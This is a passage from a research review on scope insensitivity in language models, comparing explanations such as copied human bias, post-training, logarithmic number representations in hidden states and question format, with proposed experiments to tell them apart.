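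A better test would have the model put a dollar value on a programme that saves 100, 10,000 or 1 million people, with each number in a separate chat. In one version, the model would answer immediately. In another, it would first write out general step-by-step reasoning, and in a third, it would first write out a value per life and multiply it by the number of people. If the answers were proportional to the number of people in the third version but not in the second, the specific calculation would matter more than reasoning in general. Comparing the values per life across chats would also help, because a model can multiply correctly and still be insensitive to scope. If it valued each life at $1 million when 100 people were at stake and at $100 when 1 million were, its answer would be $100 million both times.

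## Where the insensitivity comes from

At least four mechanisms could make a model's valuations change too little with the number at stake. The model may have learned from its training text to answer such questions as people do, with the same insensitivity. Post-training, in which developers reward the answers people like, may have taught it to give the same warm or cautious reply whatever the number. It may represent numbers on a compressed scale, so that 200,000 seems only a little larger than 20,000. Finally, the question may give it nothing to compare the number with, or too little room to answer. These mechanisms can work together, but they lead to different predictions.

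| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying people | Models are flat for the same goods as people, and about equally flat | Models much flatter or steeper than people |
| Post-training | A post-trained model is flatter than its base model | An equally flat base model |
| Compressed numbers | Each tenfold increase changes the answer by about the same amount, whatever the question | Proportional answers to some questions from the same model |
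| The question | A model's answers become steeper when it can compare amounts or has a wider scale | Flat answers even with comparisons and an unlimited scale |

### Copying people's valuations

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compared how GPT-5.4 and Americans value income and length of life. The study used 28 short life stories, and varied the age at death from 60 to 90 and the household income from two thirds to four thirds of a typical figure for the person's job. About 2,900 people read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 was instructed to answer as an adult American and chose between the same pairs.

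When GPT-5.4 chose without reasoning, it agreed with a randomly chosen respondent about 66 per cent of the time, while two respondents who saw the same pair agreed 61 per cent of the time. The model's rate was higher partly because people are less consistent. When they saw a pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 could not have memorised the survey's results, because nobody had published them. It had probably learned something about these preferences from text that never gives them as numbers.

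The study provides much less evidence about how value changes with the amount. Abdel Haq and colleagues put the logarithms of income and longevity into their statistical model, for people and GPT-5.4 alike, so they assumed a logarithmic shape rather than testing it. The ranges are also narrow, since within each story income at most doubles and longevity rises by at most half. Over ranges that short, a logarithm departs from a straight line by no more than 9 per cent of the total rise for income and 5 per cent for longevity. In a preliminary check, Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-4o a grid of ten incomes and ten ages at death from 59 to 95. The probability of choosing a life generally rose with both income and age at death, though the pattern was noisy in one of the three pairs of stories. This shows that GPT-4o responds to the amounts in the right direction, but not how steeply its valuations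 rise.

The study does measure the value of longevity relative to income. When GPT-5.4 chose without reasoning, its value was 44 per cent higher than the human one, but the difference was not statistically significant. When it reasoned first, its value was 126 per cent higher, a significant difference. Six older or smaller OpenAI models ranged from 72 per cent below the human value (GPT-4o mini) to 42 per cent above it (o3). These models presumably learned from much of the same text, so something other than copying must explain such a wide spread.

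What people write about money differs from what they do with it, so a model that copies their writing may not copy their decisions. When Marks and Vollberg's post-trained models rated wins and losses one at a time, the exponents were at most 0.37. The standard human estimate, which comes from choices between gambles, is about 0.88. A model that copied people's decisions would therefore give ratings much closer to linear, but one that copied their writing might not, since someone who describes winning a bet probably writes "happy" whether the prize was £2 or £10. Marks and Vollberg also point out that positive emotion words are more common than negative ones across languages, although bad events usually affect people more strongly, so a model that learns from text could overrate how good a win feels.

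Models may also reproduce what psychologists have written about people. In Experiment 1 of his donation study, Raiyan found an identifiable victim effect of d = 0.22 across all 16 models. For comparison, he cites a meta-analysis of studies in people by Lee and Feeley, which found an effect of about 0.10 for a single victim, and a large replication by Maier and colleagues, which found no effect in hypothetical donations. The effect may be larger in the models because they are reproducing a famous result. Raiyan adapted the description of Rokia from the 2007 experiment, so many of the models had probably seen it in training. His own explanation is that his stories were especially vivid and that post-training makes models respond differently from people.

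A stronger test of whether models copy people would use goods for which people's sensitivity to scope differs. People's elasticity was about 0.02 for the birds but 0.36 to 0.63 for the drinking-water risks in Herrin, so models that copy people should show a similar gap. The test would need new wording and new goods, because a model could recall the published averages for the birds.

### What post-training adds

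The main evidence for post-training as a source comes from two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B in the same experiment. The identifiable victim effect was d = 0.47 in the base model and 1.38 in the version that Meta trained to follow instructions. Raiyan concludes that post-training amplifies the effect. The last column of the table shows the standard deviation that each d implies.

| Llama 3 70B | Described child | Statistical victims | Difference | d | Standard deviation |
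|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 0.47 | $1.83 |
| Instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.38 | $0.72 |

The difference grew by only 13 cents, to 99 cents. The effect size d almost tripled mainly because the tuned model's gifts varied much less. If they had varied as much as the base model's, d would have been 0.54. The larger change was that the tuned model gave both kinds of victim nearly $2 more. This is consistent with a warm default answer, but it doesn't show that the model had become much more biased towards the child. However, the tuned model gave the child the full $5 every time, so the limit may hide a stronger preference.

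The two values of d also combine answers from different mixtures of temperatures. Raiyan's breakdown has no entry for the base model at temperature 0, where the tuned model's d was largest, at 2.73. At 0.7, where he reports both, d was 0.41 for the base model and 1.14 for the tuned model, but the differences in dollars were almost the same, at 75 and 80 cents.

Raiyan calls the comparison suggestive, not causal, because the two versions may also differ in their training data, training objectives and output constraints. The smaller pair, Llama 3 8B, provides no useful comparison, because the base version often failed to follow the answer format and left few usable answers, while the tuned version gave $5 every time. He also cites OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which had a much larger effect than GPT-OSS-20B (1.55 against −0.19), but those two models differ in size, and both are post-trained. Post-trained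 models also don't always favour the child, since GPT-5.2 gave more to the statistical victims.

All of this concerns a described child and a crisis, so it bears on scope insensitivity only indirectly. Experiment 7 could offer a more direct comparison, but Raiyan does not say whether the steep fall he reports there for Llama 3 70B was in the base or tuned version.

The exponent of about 0.07 for the base model Llama 3.1 405B is stronger evidence against post-training as the main cause. The model's ratings of money were flatter than those of most post-trained models, including the smaller Llama 3.1 70B. However, Marks and Vollberg formatted the prompt as a transcript, with labels for the system, the user and an assistant, and had the base model finish the assistant's sentence. The model may have been imitating AI assistants whose conversations appear on the web, in which case some of the flatness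 could come indirectly from other models' post-training.

### How models represent larger numbers

At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. If the hidden states for large numbers lie close together, valuations based on them might level off as the numbers grow. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured this spacing, mainly in post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

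He put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into five short sentences, such as one stating that the number is a quantity. For each number he recorded the hidden state at that point in the sentence and averaged it over the five sentences. He then measured the distance between the hidden states of all 325 pairs of numbers, and compared two main formulas for it:

linear: distance = a + b × |n₁ − n₂|

logarithmic: distance = a + b × |ln n₁ − ln n₂|

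Under the logarithmic formula, 100 and 200 are as far apart as 1 and 2. At the layers where the pattern was clearest in Llama, the logarithmic formula explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in distance, while the linear formula explained 14 to 32 per cent. The logarithmic formula also fit better in all 16 of the later layers in both models, and it fit better for lengths of time and distances in space as well as for plain numbers.

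Cacioli also trained a probe, a simple formula that reads a number's size from the hidden state. It predicts

ln n = w·h + c,

where h is the hidden state and w gives a weight to each of its 4,096 entries. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

Σ(ln n − prediction)² + λ|w|².

The last term penalises large weights, a method called ridge regression. With 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers, the probe fitted perfectly at every layer, so the quality of the fit could not show which layer represents size best. The fit also could not show that the spacing is logarithmic, because Cacioli had trained the probe to predict a logarithm. The evidence for logarithmic spacing comes from the distances. The probe provides a direction, w, in which the hidden state can be moved to represent a larger or smaller number.

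Despite its title, *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) is compatible with logarithmic spacing. Its probes predict the logarithm of each number, to keep the calculation stable, and "linearly" describes the formula that maps the hidden state to that logarithm. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) also trains ridge probes on the last token of each number to predict its logarithm.

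In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the hidden states vary most and needs no target chosen in advance. They measured how the gaps between successive powers of ten grow along that direction. A growth factor of 1 means equal gaps, as on a logarithmic scale, and 10 means that each gap is ten times the last, as on a linear scale. The factor was between 0.54 and 1.33 in six models, although in one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers were often out of order. Along the directions that best predict the number itself, the factors ranged from 1.15 to about 15. The same hidden states can therefore look compressed or nearly linear, depending on which direction a researcher measures.

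The length of numbers could produce much of this pattern, because a number's digit count grows roughly with its logarithm. AlQuabeh and colleagues also tested random strings of letters that took up as many tokens as the numbers, and found them about as compressed, with growth factors from 0.16 to 1.21. The main direction explained less of the variation for letters, which suggests that length doesn't fully explain the pattern. Cacioli separated size from length more directly and found that the logarithm of a number's size accounted for 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in distance, and its number of digits for 8 to 15 per cent.

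Compression of this kind may come from the training text. In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli found about 6 million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. The frequency of a number n was roughly proportional to n^−0.77, so 10 would appear about a sixth as often as 1. A system with limited capacity does best by distinguishing common numbers more finely than rare ones, which with frequencies like these leads to roughly logarithmic spacing. If so, compression is partly another effect of human writing, but one unrelated to what people value.

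### From a number to a price

Even on a compressed scale, 2,000 and 200,000 are far apart. Cacioli had the models compare quantities written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", and found that Llama needed a difference of about 20 per cent to tell them apart reliably. Getting from 2,000 to 200,000 takes about 25 successive increases of 20 per cent. A model that gives the same answer for 2,000 birds and 200,000 birds therefore probably has not confused the two numbers.

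Compression flattens valuations only if the model turns its compressed representation into a price without undoing the compression. If the price rises linearly with position on a logarithmic scale, then V = a + c ln N. If the model instead multiplies a value per bird by the number of birds, the price can be proportional to that number, however the model represents it internally. Compression also doesn't explain why a valuation would fall as the number grows, as the average gift did in Raiyan's Experiment 7. In forced choices, compression could act through noise, because a model that reads numbers with errors proportional to their size appears to have logarithmic utility even if it values every life equally.

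A model with logarithmic spacing does not necessarily use it. Both of Cacioli's main models did no better than chance when comparing durations or distances, although the spacing was logarithmic for those too. Cacioli also shifted the hidden states along w while the models answered 200 comparison questions, and compared the effect on their answers with the effect of shifts in random directions. In early layers, the effect of shifting along w was 4.1 times as large. In later layers, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, it was only 1.2 times as large.

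The same method could test whether a model's valuations depend on its number representations. An experimenter could ask the model what a plan to save 2,000 birds is worth, and shift its hidden state for "2,000" towards the one for "200,000" without changing the text. If the price changed as it does when the number in the text is 200,000, and random shifts of the same size had little effect, the model would be using this representation to set its price. If equal shifts also raised the price by equal amounts, the price would follow the logarithmic scale directly.

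A simpler check is to measure the spacing both when a model sees one amount and when it sees a full list. If the spacing stayed the same while the ratings became more linear, compression alone could not explain the flat ratings.

### Flat ratings and good choices in one model

GPT-5 nano gave flat ratings to single amounts of money but chose almost perfectly between gambles over the same sums. If the model could use only a compressed version of those sums, its choices should have been poor too. Compression could still explain the ratings if the model has a second way of handling numbers. Levy and Geva, whose work Cacioli discusses, found that models also represent numbers digit by digit. GPT-5 nano might use those digits for exact arithmetic when choosing and a rough representation of size when rating, but nobody has shown that it does.

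Copying people's behaviour does not explain the models' choices well either. When people choose between gambles, they typically weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain (estimates are 2.25 and 1.96), but the figure for Marks and Vollberg's models was between 0.88 and 1.59. Copying text is a better explanation, since textbooks solve gambles by calculating the average payoff, whereas people describing their winnings rarely calculate anything. But unless someone checks what the training text contains, this explanation could fit almost any pair of results. The post-training explanation has the same weakness. Developers may reward warm answers about feelings and correct answers to sums, which would produce both results in GPT-5 nano but would not explain the base model's flat ratings.

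The simplest explanation for the contrast is the form of the question, since a choice offers a comparison that an isolated rating lacks. Marks and Vollberg conclude that a model constructs its valuation when asked, rather than looking it up on a fixed internal scale. It relies on general associations between events and feelings when given only one amount, but can work out each rating from the others when given several.

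This explains when the flatness disappears, but not why isolated answers are so flat. A model with nothing to compare could have rated every small sum low, or given widely scattered ratings. The flatness probably has a second cause, most likely an association learned from text, such as between winning and feeling happy or between dying birds and a modest donation. The water-quality votes are consistent with this, since they were also nearly flat and the upper limit of a rating scale can't explain why.

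The evidence that learned associations and the lack of comparison together cause the insensitivity comes mostly from small sums of money, and from only two models in the comparative settings. To test this explanation on animals, an experimenter could ask the base and post-trained versions of one model to value saving 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds, first in separate prompts and then in a list. If the explanation is right, both versions' values should barely change with the number of birds in separate prompts but rise more steeply in the list. If only the post-trained version's values stayed flat, post-training would be the better explanation. If both versions' values stayed flat even in the list, with no limit on the answer, it would become more plausible that the model represents numbers in a compressed form, or that it is consistently indifferent to how many birds survive.
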